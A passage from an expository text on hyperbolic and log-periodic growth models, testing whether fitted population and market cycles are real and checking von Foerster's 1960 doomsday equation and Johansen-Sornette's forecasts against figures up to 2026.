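With a = 1, b = 2, a starting population of 1 and a delay of 20, the capacity is 1 + 2×1 = 3 for the first 20 time units. The population follows a logistic curve up to 3 and stays there. The capacity then begins to reflect this growth and rises to 1 + 2×3 = 7. The population climbs to 7, and later to 15 and 31. The graph is a staircase whose steps each last about as long as the delay.

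When b is above 1, the population eventually grows by a factor of about b at each step, so growth is exponential on average. When b = 1, each step adds the same amount and average growth is only linear, although Yukalov and colleagues group this case with the exponential ones. When b is between 0 and 1, the steps become smaller and the population approaches a/(1 − b). *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity* (2012) finds the same division between unlimited and limited stepwise growth. According to *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023), such steps are typical only of populations in which births exceed deaths and members compete.

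The staircase cannot end in a singularity. As long as the capacity is positive, competition can only reduce growth, so the growth rate never exceeds 1. Korotayev's population model also has a lag, but it still has a singularity because its growth rate has no such limit.

A population that damages its capacity can oscillate instead. With b = −2 and enough natural capacity at the start, the oscillations die away if the delay is shorter than about 1.2 time units. If the delay is longer, they grow until the capacity falls to zero and the population dies out at a finite time.

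Yukalov and colleagues also consider populations that cooperate, which changes the minus sign in the equation to a plus and makes a singularity possible. If a, b and the starting population are all 1, the capacity stays at 2 during the delay, and the population becomes infinite after ln 3 (about 1.1) time units, provided the delay is at least that long. With a shorter delay, the capacity starts to grow before then. Because capacity is in the denominator, its growth weakens the effect of cooperation and postpones the singularity. If the delay is short enough, the singularity disappears and growth becomes exponential.

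## Testing whether a fitted cycle is real

Overshoot, innovation and delay can all produce cycles, so finding one in a growth record would be no surprise. The difficulty is that a curve with a cosine in it will also fit random wobbles. Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, warn that fitting a log-periodic curve always yields some result, whether or not it deserves trust. A real cycle should therefore fit better than the cycles that the same method finds in data without any. The test has six steps:

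1. Count the free parameters, the data points and the cycles that the record covers.
2. Fit the trend and remove it.
3. Compute a periodogram, which shows how strongly the remainder swings at each frequency.
4. Simulate many records with the same trend and dates, correlated noise and no cycle.
5. Analyse the simulated records exactly as you analysed the real one, and count how many show an equally good cycle.
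6. Refit the curve without the latest data, and check whether the cycle improves the forecast of those data.

Johansen and Sornette applied the first three steps to their fit to world population and repeated the fit on shortened records, but they reported no simulations.

### Counting parameters and cycles

The population formula has seven constants: A, B, C, t_c, z, ω and φ. All seven are fitted to the data, so 18 points leave 11 degrees of freedom. Johansen and Sornette argue that only t_c, z and ω matter, because linear regression supplies A, B and C once the others are set, and φ only sets a unit of time. But estimating A, B, C and φ from the data still uses four degrees of freedom.

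With t_c = 2056 and ω = 6.3, the record covers

(6.3/2π)·ln(2056/58) ≈ 3.6 cycles.

Only four data points, for the years 0, 1000, 1250 and 1500, cover the first 1.3 cycles. The fitted cycle changes the modelled population by about 8 per cent, or 24 million people when the total is 300 million. Estimates for AD 1 can easily be wrong by 100 million, so the early swings are too small to detect, which leaves only the 2.3 cycles since 1500 to test.

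Adding the cycle cuts the typical error almost fourfold. If the errors were independent, that would improve the Bayesian information criterion by about 40 points, even after the penalty for the cycle's three extra constants. Analysts usually treat 10 points as very strong evidence, so the case for the cycle depends on whether the errors are independent.

### Reading a Lomb periodogram

Ordinary spectral analysis needs evenly spaced data, which historical records rarely provide, but the Lomb periodogram works with any spacing. For each trial frequency ω, it fits a·cos(ω·ln τ) + b·sin(ω·ln τ) to the detrended data by least squares and calculates the "power", which is how much of the variation the fit explains. The power peaks at frequencies where a regular cycle fits well.

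The usual scale makes the average power of pure noise equal to 1. The chance that noise exceeds a height h at one given frequency is then e^−h. With M independent frequencies to search, the chance of at least one peak that high is

1 − (1 − e^−h)^M.

*Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data* (Huang, Johansen and colleagues, 1999) sets M equal to the number of data points. The table applies the paper's formula to the peaks that Johansen and Sornette report for population.

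| Record | Points | Cycles covered | Peak height | Chance from independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1998 | 18 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 22% |
| 1000–1998 | 17 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 11% |
| 1250–1998 | 16 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 4% |
| 1500–1998 | 15 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 3% |
| 0–1990 | 17 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 44% |
| 0–1970 | 15 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 40% |

Johansen and Sornette write that the peak clearly stands out in seven of their eight spectra, but by this formula the full record's peak is unremarkable. The formula is rough for so few points. A small-sample version gives about 9 per cent for the full record and well under 1 per cent for the record from 1500. Both versions assume independent errors and a trend known in advance, and neither holds for population data.

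### How noise turns into a cycle

Suppose a historian has good population estimates for 1000 and 1500 and draws a smooth curve between them to estimate the population in 1250. The error in the 1250 figure is a blend of the errors in the other two. All three points may then lie above the trend and look like part of a swing, though only two are measurements. Interpolation removes fast fluctuations and keeps slow ones. Fitting a flexible trend then removes the slowest, because the trend bends to follow them. The medium-length fluctuations remain and show up as a peak in the periodogram.

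Huang and colleagues found that running totals have the same effect. Each total includes every past error, so the power of the noise falls as 1/ω² and slow swings dominate. The length of the record limits how slow these swings can be. The most likely result is about 1.5 cycles over the whole record, with an amplitude that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of points. If the dates are evenly spaced in ln τ, the swings look log-periodic.

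One simulation generated 1,000 records of 100 events each from a pure power law with no cycle. A peak significant at the 1 per cent level appeared in 99.4 per cent of the records, compared with the 1 per cent expected from the formula for independent noise.

World population meets both conditions. Each year's population is the previous year's plus births minus deaths, so a plague or a baby boom affects the count in later years. The gaps between Johansen and Sornette's dates shrink from 1,000 years to 8, a factor of 125, but in ln τ they shrink only about fivefold. A cumulative count of inventions would behave similarly.

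However, this mechanism doesn't fully explain the population cycle. It tends to produce 1.5 cycles over the record (an ω of about 2.6), whereas the fit has 3.6. In the simulations, swings of up to 2.5 cycles still appeared about 10 per cent of the time, so noise could produce the 2.3 cycles since 1500, but it would produce 3.6 less often.

### Sornette's group tests its own claims

Huang and colleagues, including Johansen and Sornette, call for a reassessment of earlier reports of log-periodicity, including several by Johansen and Sornette themselves. They compared 27 sequences of earthquake aftershocks in southern California with simulated sequences. Seven had faster cycles than the simulations usually produced and six had taller peaks, but no sequence had both. They concluded that noise explains most of the pattern and that determining whether it explains the rest would take about ten times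 as many events.

Running totals can also hide a real cycle. Huang and colleagues generated 30-point records with a 10 per cent log-periodic swing at ω = 7. The periodogram easily detected the swing in the growth rates but not in the running totals. This is another reason to test the growth between dates as well as the total.

Huang, Saleur and Sornette applied the full simulation test to a well-known case in *Re-examination of log-periodicity observed in the seismic precursors*. In 1995 Sornette and Charles Sammis had fitted the accumulated strain released by smaller earthquakes before the Loma Prieta earthquake, which struck California in October 1989. A plain power law dated the main shock to 1990.3 ± 4.1. Adding a log-periodic cycle gave 1989.9 ± 0.8, which seemed a large improvement.

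If the noise were independent, the cycle's peak would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of arising by accident. The re-examination then generated 1,000 artificial histories with similar times and magnitudes but no built-in cycle, and fitted each in the same way as the real data. About a quarter matched the log-periodic formula better than the real data did. Peaks like the real one were 56 per cent as common as the most common kind of peak. Singularity dates close to the one fitted to the real data were also common, because a singular curve fitted to data that end in 1988 has to put the singularity somewhat later.

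The paper also explains that the test must count tall peaks that noise produces at any frequency. Counting only those at exactly the observed ω would make any peak look rare. That narrower count is fair only if a theory predicted the frequency beforehand, and no theory predicts ω for population or technology.

The 1995 paper also forecast an earthquake near the Kommandorski Islands in 1996.3 ± 1.1. Other researchers expected a magnitude of 7.5 to 8.5 there, but the largest earthquake between 1994 and 1998 reached only 6.6. One failed forecast proves little, but forecasts are a stronger test than fits because nobody can adjust the constants once the outcome is known.

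For population, an analyst can simulate records without a cycle by adding random errors to the plain trend. Each error carries over part of the previous one, and less of it across longer gaps. The analyst interpolates the simulated figures wherever demographers interpolated the real ones, then fits all seven constants to each record and notes its tallest peak. If 200 out of 1,000 records have a peak at least as tall as the real one, noise alone produces such a peak 20 per cent of the time.

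### A Bayesian test on stock prices

*A Bayesian Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (Chang and Feigenbaum, 2004) tested a model by Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Sornette in which herding makes the risk of a crash rise log-periodically. Rational investors demand higher returns when the risk is higher, so prices follow a log-periodic curve too.

Chang and Feigenbaum tested the log-periodic model on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of American shares, from January 1983 to the crash of October 1987. They used returns rather than price levels because random shocks to prices accumulate in this model. They used the Bayes factor to compare it with a rival model with steady average growth and no cycle. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the data, with each probability averaged over all the parameter values considered plausible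 beforehand. A ratio above 1 favours the log-periodic model. Averaging penalises a model that fits well only for a few finely tuned parameter values.

| Plausible values beforehand | Ignoring the crash itself | Including the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 0.75 | 1.96 |
| Narrow range around the best-fitting curve | 0.014 | 0.135 |

These figures measure time in trading days. In calendar time, the narrow range gives 0.0066 when the crash is left out.

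The one result in the model's favour comes from its prediction that a crash was likely around that date, not from its oscillations. With the wide range, the data gave almost no information about the frequency, amplitude or phase. The average ω was 6.40 before the analysis and 6.43 after, with no less uncertainty. The narrow range did badly because the curve that best fits price levels isn't the one that best explains daily returns.

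Chang and Feigenbaum present this as evidence against one explanation, not log-periodic patterns in general. They describe a study by Graf von Bothmer and Meister that fitted every 750-day stretch of the Dow Jones index between 1912 and 2000. When the fit matched a chosen profile, a crash followed within a year 54 per cent of the time.

### How loosely the data fix the critical time

Brée, Challet and Peirano, in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, examined how much a fit worsens when its constants change. They fitted the 834 days before the 1987 crash of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index and measured how steeply the squared error rises in each direction around the best fit. The steepest rise was more than a billion times the shallowest. They call such functions "sloppy" because some combinations of constants can change a great deal with almost no effect on the fit.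 The critical time was among the least tightly constrained constants, and changes in it could be partly offset by changes in ω and φ.

They then made 1,000 artificial series by adding correlated noise like that of the Hang Seng to a true log-periodic curve. The average estimate of t_c settled on the right date about 60 trading days before it. But an analyst has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the time remaining until t_c. A 95 per cent range therefore runs from today to a date twice as far away as t_c.

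In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (2011), Sornette, Woodard and colleagues accept that sloppiness is real but argue that good methods can handle it. They search widely for starting values, keep several good fits instead of one, and repeat the analysis with different starting dates. To measure uncertainty, they shuffle the residuals in blocks of 25 days, which preserves correlations up to about a month. When they tested this on artificial series that ended 60 days before the singularity, the estimates of t_c averaged 4 days too early, with a standard deviation of 20 days.

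The two sides differ more in their conclusions than in their estimates. One finds an uncertainty of half the remaining time and the other a third, both using data that really contained a log-periodic cycle. For a singularity 58 years away, those proportions would give a standard deviation of 19 to 29 years, so Johansen and Sornette's ± 10 years looks too narrow, although the right proportion for population depends on the noise in the population data.

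### Better ways to fit the curve

Filimonov and Sornette made the fitting itself much more reliable. They replaced the cycle and its phase with two terms:

C·cos(ω·ln τ − φ) = C₁·cos(ω·ln τ) + C₂·sin(ω·ln τ).

For any chosen t_c, ω and trend exponent, ordinary regression now gives the other four constants exactly. The search therefore covers three constants instead of four and has far fewer false solutions. It tries every candidate t_c in turn, as in a fit of the plain trend, and finds the best exponent and ω for each. In six-month stretches of the Shanghai index, it never found more than three distinct solutions for a given t_c.

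This solves a computing problem but doesn't show whether the fitted cycle is real. The curve still has seven constants, and a reliable search will find a best-fitting cycle even in pure noise.

The group also accepts only fits with ω between 6 and 13, a range drawn from past bubbles. Slower cycles blend into the trend, and faster ones follow random noise. Three of Johansen and Sornette's eight population fits fail this test, with ω at 5.8, 5.5 and 4.9, and the other five barely pass.

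*A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals* (2009) treats the errors as deviations that tend to return to the curve. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (2019) cites the group's later methods, which forecast a range of dates using a modified profile likelihood, a measure of how well each date fits once the other constants have been adjusted. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) still uses the 2011 scheme, combining it with Lomb periodograms to study Iranian shares.

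### From markets and earthquakes to one history

The findings about noise apply to technology almost unchanged, because they concern how researchers handle data in any field. Sloppiness also applies, since it comes from the formula. Chang and Feigenbaum's Bayes factors do not apply, because they test a theory about investors.

The favourable evidence from finance is harder to apply to world history. A pattern that is followed by a crash 54 per cent of the time can be useful, but measuring that rate takes many occurrences, and there is only one world history. Johansen and Sornette point out that ω near 6 agrees with earlier results for other systems. But in the Loma Prieta simulations, which contained no cycle, the fitted ω mostly fell between 3.2 and 7.0, so similar values in different fields may partly reflect similar fitting methods.

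Studying several technologies together could partly make up for the shortage of histories. Huang and colleagues averaged the periodograms of many aftershock sequences, which makes a shared frequency easier to detect even when the cycles are out of phase. Researchers could do the same with long records of computing, storage and bandwidth. But these technologies influence one another, so six records would provide fewer than six independent tests.

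### Why a better fit does not support the singularity

Even a real cycle would say little about t_c, because the other constants can compensate when t_c moves. A later singularity compresses the record in ln τ, so ω has to rise to fit in the same number of turns. Keeping 3.6 cycles between AD 0 and 1998 requires

ω = 22.5 / ln[t_c/(t_c − 1998)].

Johansen and Sornette's solutions follow this rule closely:

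| Singularity | ω from the rule | ω in their fit | z in their fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 (data to 1990) | 5.9 | 5.8 | −1.24 |
| 2056 | 6.3 | 6.3 | −1.39 |
| 2079 | 6.9 | 6.9 | −1.7 |

The trend exponent z also steepens as t_c moves later. Neither ω nor z has a value known from elsewhere, so the cycle alone can't be used to determine t_c. If t_c is far enough in the future, ln τ changes almost linearly with calendar time, and the log-periodic cycle becomes an ordinary cycle of fixed length, which doesn't require a singularity.

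A fitted cycle can make the date look more certain even when the cycle is only noise. In the artificial Loma Prieta histories, the spread of fitted dates was 7.8 years without the cycle and 6.8 years with it. Huang, Saleur and Sornette suggest that the cosine absorbs the most likely form of noise, which makes the rest of the fit more stable.

The almost fourfold drop in error comes from comparing two curves that both become infinite. Testing the singularity would require adding a cycle to a trend that stays finite, such as a double-exponential or a hyperbola that slows down, and checking whether the singular curve still fits better.

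## Extrapolating the curve and checking the forecast

Curves that fit the past equally well can give very different values for the future, so we can use later data to choose between them. The 1960 population equation reached its critical time on 13 November 2026. Johansen and Sornette's path for the Dow Jones index also gives a value for 2026, so we can now check both.

### Writing a forecast that can fail

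The critical time itself makes a poor test, because the population cannot become infinite and the curve is bound to fail by then. A useful forecast gives values for earlier dates and states how large an error would refute the curve. For the 1960 equation, it could have read:

- **Series:** world population, as estimated by the United Nations
- **Expected values:** 3.6 billion in mid-1974, 4.7 billion in mid-1987 and 6.8 billion in October 1999
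- **Refutation:** an error of 14 per cent or more, which is twice the typical error of the original fit
- **Rival:** exponential growth from 3 billion in 1960 at 1.5 per cent a year, the curve's own growth rate at that time

The test dates must be late enough for the curve and its rival to differ. Take a hyperbola and an exponential that start with the same level and growth rate. Once a fraction s of the time to t_c has passed, the hyperbola is higher by a factor of

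e^(−s)/(1 − s).

This reaches 1.14 at s = 0.43. For the 1960 equation that is 29 years, so population figures could not have separated the two curves before about 1989. Their growth rates differ by 14 per cent sooner, at s = 1/8, or after about eight years, but growth rates are noisier.

### The population equation at its date

The table uses the original constants. The actual values follow United Nations figures, and the last is from DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

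| Date | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 11% too low |
| Mid-1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6% too low |
| Mid-1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | about zero |
| October 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 14% too high |
| October 2011 | 12 | 7.0 | 75% too high |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8.0 | almost 6 times the actual figure |
| October 2026 | 2,100 | 8.3 | about 250 times the actual figure |

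For three decades the real population was above the curve. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the equation did better than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, when the curve overtook the real figures. By the 14 per cent rule, the equation failed at the end of 1999, 27 years before its predicted doomsday. Moving t_c to May 2032, the late end of the published error range, delays the failure only until about 2009.

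The growth rate departed from the curve before the population total did. Johansen and Sornette put the peak growth rate at 2.1 per cent a year, in 1970. On the curve, growth would have kept rising, to 2.4 per cent by the mid-1980s, but the actual rate in that decade was 1.8 per cent. The 1987 population figure was still close to the curve because the population had moved ahead of it by the 1970s and took about two decades to lose that lead. By 2026, growth had fallen to a little over 0.8 per cent a year.

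The exponential model gives 8.1 billion for November 2026, within 3 per cent of the actual figure. This is partly luck, because growth was above the model's 1.5 per cent until the early 1990s and has been below it since, so the two errors nearly cancel. Even so, assuming in 1960 that growth would stop accelerating would have produced a much better forecast than the singularity model.

Demographers attacked the equation from the start. One objection, according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true, but it rules out only the last part of the curve, from mid-2025, when the doubling time fell below nine months. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate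 its unreliability". He was wrong, since the equation stayed within 14 per cent of the real population for almost four decades.

### Forecast or warning?

The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the equation in Science in October 2026. In a passage that Slashdot quoted, he calls its failure a cautionary tale about "the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The equation rests on two thousand years of estimates, but the latest ones do most to determine t_c, and they came from exceptional decades when medicine and sanitation were cutting death rates while birth rates stayed high. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the equation failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

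Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, objects that Birchenall's review misses the joke. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed behaviour was hopeless, and that people should limit population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it. The paper called such a control a "people-stat", by analogy with a thermostat. Rocha also sees a wider argument in the paper, that extrapolating from the past of complex systems will fail because they adapt.

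The paper's subtitle supports him, because it says population will approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown" in the last two millennia. In 1962 von Foerster and colleagues replied to their critics in "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Zaccone and Trachenko's population model includes a scenario in which numbers crash by 2064, and Zaccone draws the same distinction in Gizmodo's *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests*, where he stresses that the scenario is an illustration and not a forecast.

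Rocha's objection shows that von Foerster did not believe in doomsday, but the equation still fails as a projection. A projection describes what will happen if present behaviour continues, and this one relied on larger populations growing faster. That stopped being true around 1970, without any famine or shortage of space. The paper had called for the world to halve its birth rate, and the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Crediting the warning with this decline would require evidence that it changed how many children people had.

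### The Dow Jones path

Johansen and Sornette extended their fitted curve from about 11,000 points at the start of 2000 to 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. They added that values closer to the singularity should be taken with a "hand-full of salt".

The Dow never closed above 31,000 in 2018–2020. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it ended 2025 at about 48,000. To reach 100,000 in 2026, it would have had to more than double within the year. Its largest annual gain so far was about 82 per cent, in 1915.

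An exponential also did better for the Dow. The index rose from 66 to 11,497 during the twentieth century, an average of 5.3 per cent a year. Growth at that rate would put it at 32,000 at the end of 2019, when it was actually 28,500, and at 44,000 at the end of 2025. Growth sped up from 4.7 per cent a year in 2000–2019 to about 9 per cent in 2020–2025. But part of the increase was inflation, and six years are too few to establish a trend in share prices.

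Johansen and Sornette took some encouragement from predictions in popular books of 1999 that the Dow would reach 40,000 around 2016 or 100,000 in 2020. Those predictions were even further off than the curve. Their agreement with it was weak support, since all these forecasts were made at the end of the same long boom.

The population curve from the same paper fared worse. Its trend gives about 14 billion people for 2026, and the fitted cycle shifts that by at most 8 per cent in either direction, so the forecast is between 13 and 16 billion whatever the cycle's phase. The actual figure is 8.3 billion. The paper's curve without a cycle gives 12 to 13 billion. Adding the cycle reduced the fitting error almost fourfold but did not improve the forecast.

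### Three readings of a critical date

Few people who fit singular curves expect anything to become infinite. They disagree about what happens instead.

Kurzweil expects acceleration to continue, with machines reaching human-level intelligence by 2029 and a technological singularity in 2045, after which people without such machines could no longer follow the pace of change. Korotayev replies that there is no reason to expect technological growth to speed up by several orders of magnitude near the fitted date of 2029. He points out that population followed nearly the same curve and then departed from it. But if AI systems take over research, technology could keep accelerating while the population levels off.

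Johansen and Sornette read t_c as a change of regime. The present era must end around 2052, they argue, and no invention of the familiar kind can prevent it, because inventions feed the acceleration that leads to the singularity. They sketch several possible successors:

- a severe recession as the Earth's resources fail, perhaps with rich communities living behind fortifications
- a smooth move to industry that fits within ecological limits
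- a society that values knowledge, which people can share without using it up, above material goods
- the settlement of other planets, followed by renewed acceleration towards another singularity centuries later

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza also expected a change of regime, and he built the rounding-off into his equation. For a hyperbola, the yearly increase in population is C/τ², which becomes infinite at t_c. Kapitza added a constant to the denominator:

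dN/dt = C/[(t₁ − t)² + T²].

The increase now peaks at t₁ and then declines, and T sets how many years the transition takes. The solution is

N = (C/T)·[π/2 + arctan((t − t₁)/T)],

which levels off at πC/T. His constants of 1996 were C = 186 billion, t₁ = 2007 and T = 42 years, so the limit is about 14 billion.

Korotayev and Leonid Grinin interpret the date as an inflection point, where growth begins to slow. Korotayev places this point at 1973 for population and world output. In Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, he says that one technological singularity already occurred in 2018. He also says that another wave of acceleration will begin around 2030 and lead to a second singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. He expects the 2030s to bring more progress than the 2010s but no more acceleration than the 1950s and 1960s.

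| Reading | The 2020s | Later | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued acceleration (Kurzweil) | human-level machines by 2029 | singularity in 2045 | AI still well below human level in the 2030s |
| Change of regime (Johansen and Sornette, Kapitza) | transition under way | new regime by about 2062 at the latest | the old pattern of growth continuing past that date |
| Inflection (Korotayev, Grinin) | slow progress until about 2030 | a limited wave, then a long slowdown | faster growth in the 2030s than in the 1950s and 1960s |

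Technology in late 2026 does not fit any of these readings completely. AI is the best evidence for Kurzweil, since the length of the software tasks it can complete has recently doubled every four months or less. But progress has slowed since the 1990s in other technologies he originally based his case on, such as memory chips.

The same progress fits poorly with the inflection reading. Korotayev said in the interview, given during the coronavirus pandemic, that experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of twelve fields of AI. He also expected medicine to lead the next wave, with "smart" self-regulating systems arriving around 2030. AI agents fit that description fairly well, but they came several years early and from computing rather than medicine. He could answer that AI is one of the "few isolated areas" in which he expected acceleration to continue. World output supports him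 so far, growing at roughly 3 per cent a year, compared with 4.8 per cent in 1947–1973. His reading fails if AI lifts world growth above 4.8 per cent a year for a decade.

His more general argument for a slowdown is weaker. He reasons that the number of possible discoveries is limited because the universe contains a limited amount of matter and physicists are running out of elementary particles to discover. However, most inventions are new arrangements of known materials, and even a few kinds of particles can be arranged in an enormous number of ways.

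Population is the best evidence for the regime-change reading, because its growth has slowed much as Kapitza's equation requires. With his 1996 constants, the equation gives 8.9 billion people for late 2026, which is 7 per cent too many. Exponential growth at the 1996 rate of about 1.4 per cent gives nearly the same number, so the population level alone is not strong support. The equation also puts the peak in percentage growth, 1.7 per cent, in 1989, about two decades late. The coming decades will be a better test, because his curve reaches 11.7 billion in the mid-2080s, when the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion.

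### Can rounding-off explain away any result?

The obvious objection to rounding-off is that it makes the theory impossible to refute. Accelerating growth is taken as support for the singular curve, but so is a slowdown, since it can be explained as the start of the transition.

Johansen and Sornette expected readers to dismiss their curve because population growth was already slowing. They replied that friction and the finite size of any real system always smooth a singularity, as friction does for their spinning coin, but that the transition still happens.

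The physics is sound, and physicists can test it by spinning a heavier coin or removing the air and seeing whether the rounding-off changes as the theory requires. Historians cannot run such a test because there is only one world history. Johansen and Sornette also invoked rounding-off about 30 years after growth had peaked, and they gave no formula for its size. The demographic transition explains the same slowdown without a singularity, so the slowdown is not evidence for one account over the other.

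Rounding-off becomes testable once someone gives it a fixed size. Suppose a defender of the 1960 equation adds a slowdown of the kind Yakovenko used:

N = C/√(τ² + T²).

No single T fits the whole population record, so this version of the excuse fails. With C = 180 billion, setting T to 21.7 years gives the correct population of 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026, but it gives 4.0 billion for 1987, when there were 5 billion people. It also makes population growth stop on doomsday, when the real population was still growing by about 70 million a year. Kapitza's equation is better science because it makes specific numerical predictions that can be tested, and some have turned out wrong.

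The forecast of a new regime by 2052 ± 10 is also hard to test, because the proposed successors range from collapse to the settlement of space, and almost any world in 2062 would match one of them. Korotayev similarly writes that the 1960 equation really implied that the old growth pattern was about to end, and that this began to come true within a few years. But every singular curve implies that its own pattern will end before t_c, since nothing real becomes infinite. At most, t_c gives the latest possible date for that end, and the trend broke more than half a century earlier.

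To make "change of regime" a real forecast, its supporters would have to name a measurable sign of the new regime, such as zero population growth, and a date by which it must appear. They would also have to fix T from data available beforehand.

### How a cycle can excuse a miss

Adding a cycle gives forecasters another way to explain away a failed forecast, because they can call any shortfall a downswing. In the 1960 equation the percentage growth rate is N/C, which gives 2.7 per cent a year for the 1985 population of 4.9 billion. Actual growth was about 1.8 per cent. If the growth coefficient is given a 50-year cycle with ε = 0.3 and a trough in 1985, the expected rate falls to 0.7 × 2.7, or 1.9 per cent, which is close to the actual rate.

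If the trough is in 1985, the next peak is in 2010. The population was then about 7 billion, so the trend growth rate was 3.9 per cent and the peak rate was 1.3 times that, or 5.1 per cent. Actual growth was 1.2 per cent, so adding the cycle makes this miss larger, although it accounted for the first one.

A forecaster who can still adjust the phase can move the trough to 2010, which lowers the expected rate to 2.7 per cent. This is still more than double the actual figure, so the forecaster also has to raise ε to about 0.7. If the constants can be changed after every miss, the forecast can never fail. Publishing the period, phase and amplitude in advance prevents this. The amplitude has to be included because a large enough downswing could account for almost any slowdown.

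Forecasting with a log-periodic cycle also requires a fixed t_c, because changing it shifts every peak and trough. With t_c = 2050, a scaling ratio of 2.7 and a peak in 2000, the next trough falls in about 2020 and the next peak in about 2032. If the trough came ten years late, the forecast would have failed. Refitting with a later t_c would produce a new forecast, which would need new data to test it. Johansen and Sornette met this standard for the Dow. Their values for 2018–2020 and 2026 came from a curve that already included the cycle, so a cyclical downswing cannot explain the miss.
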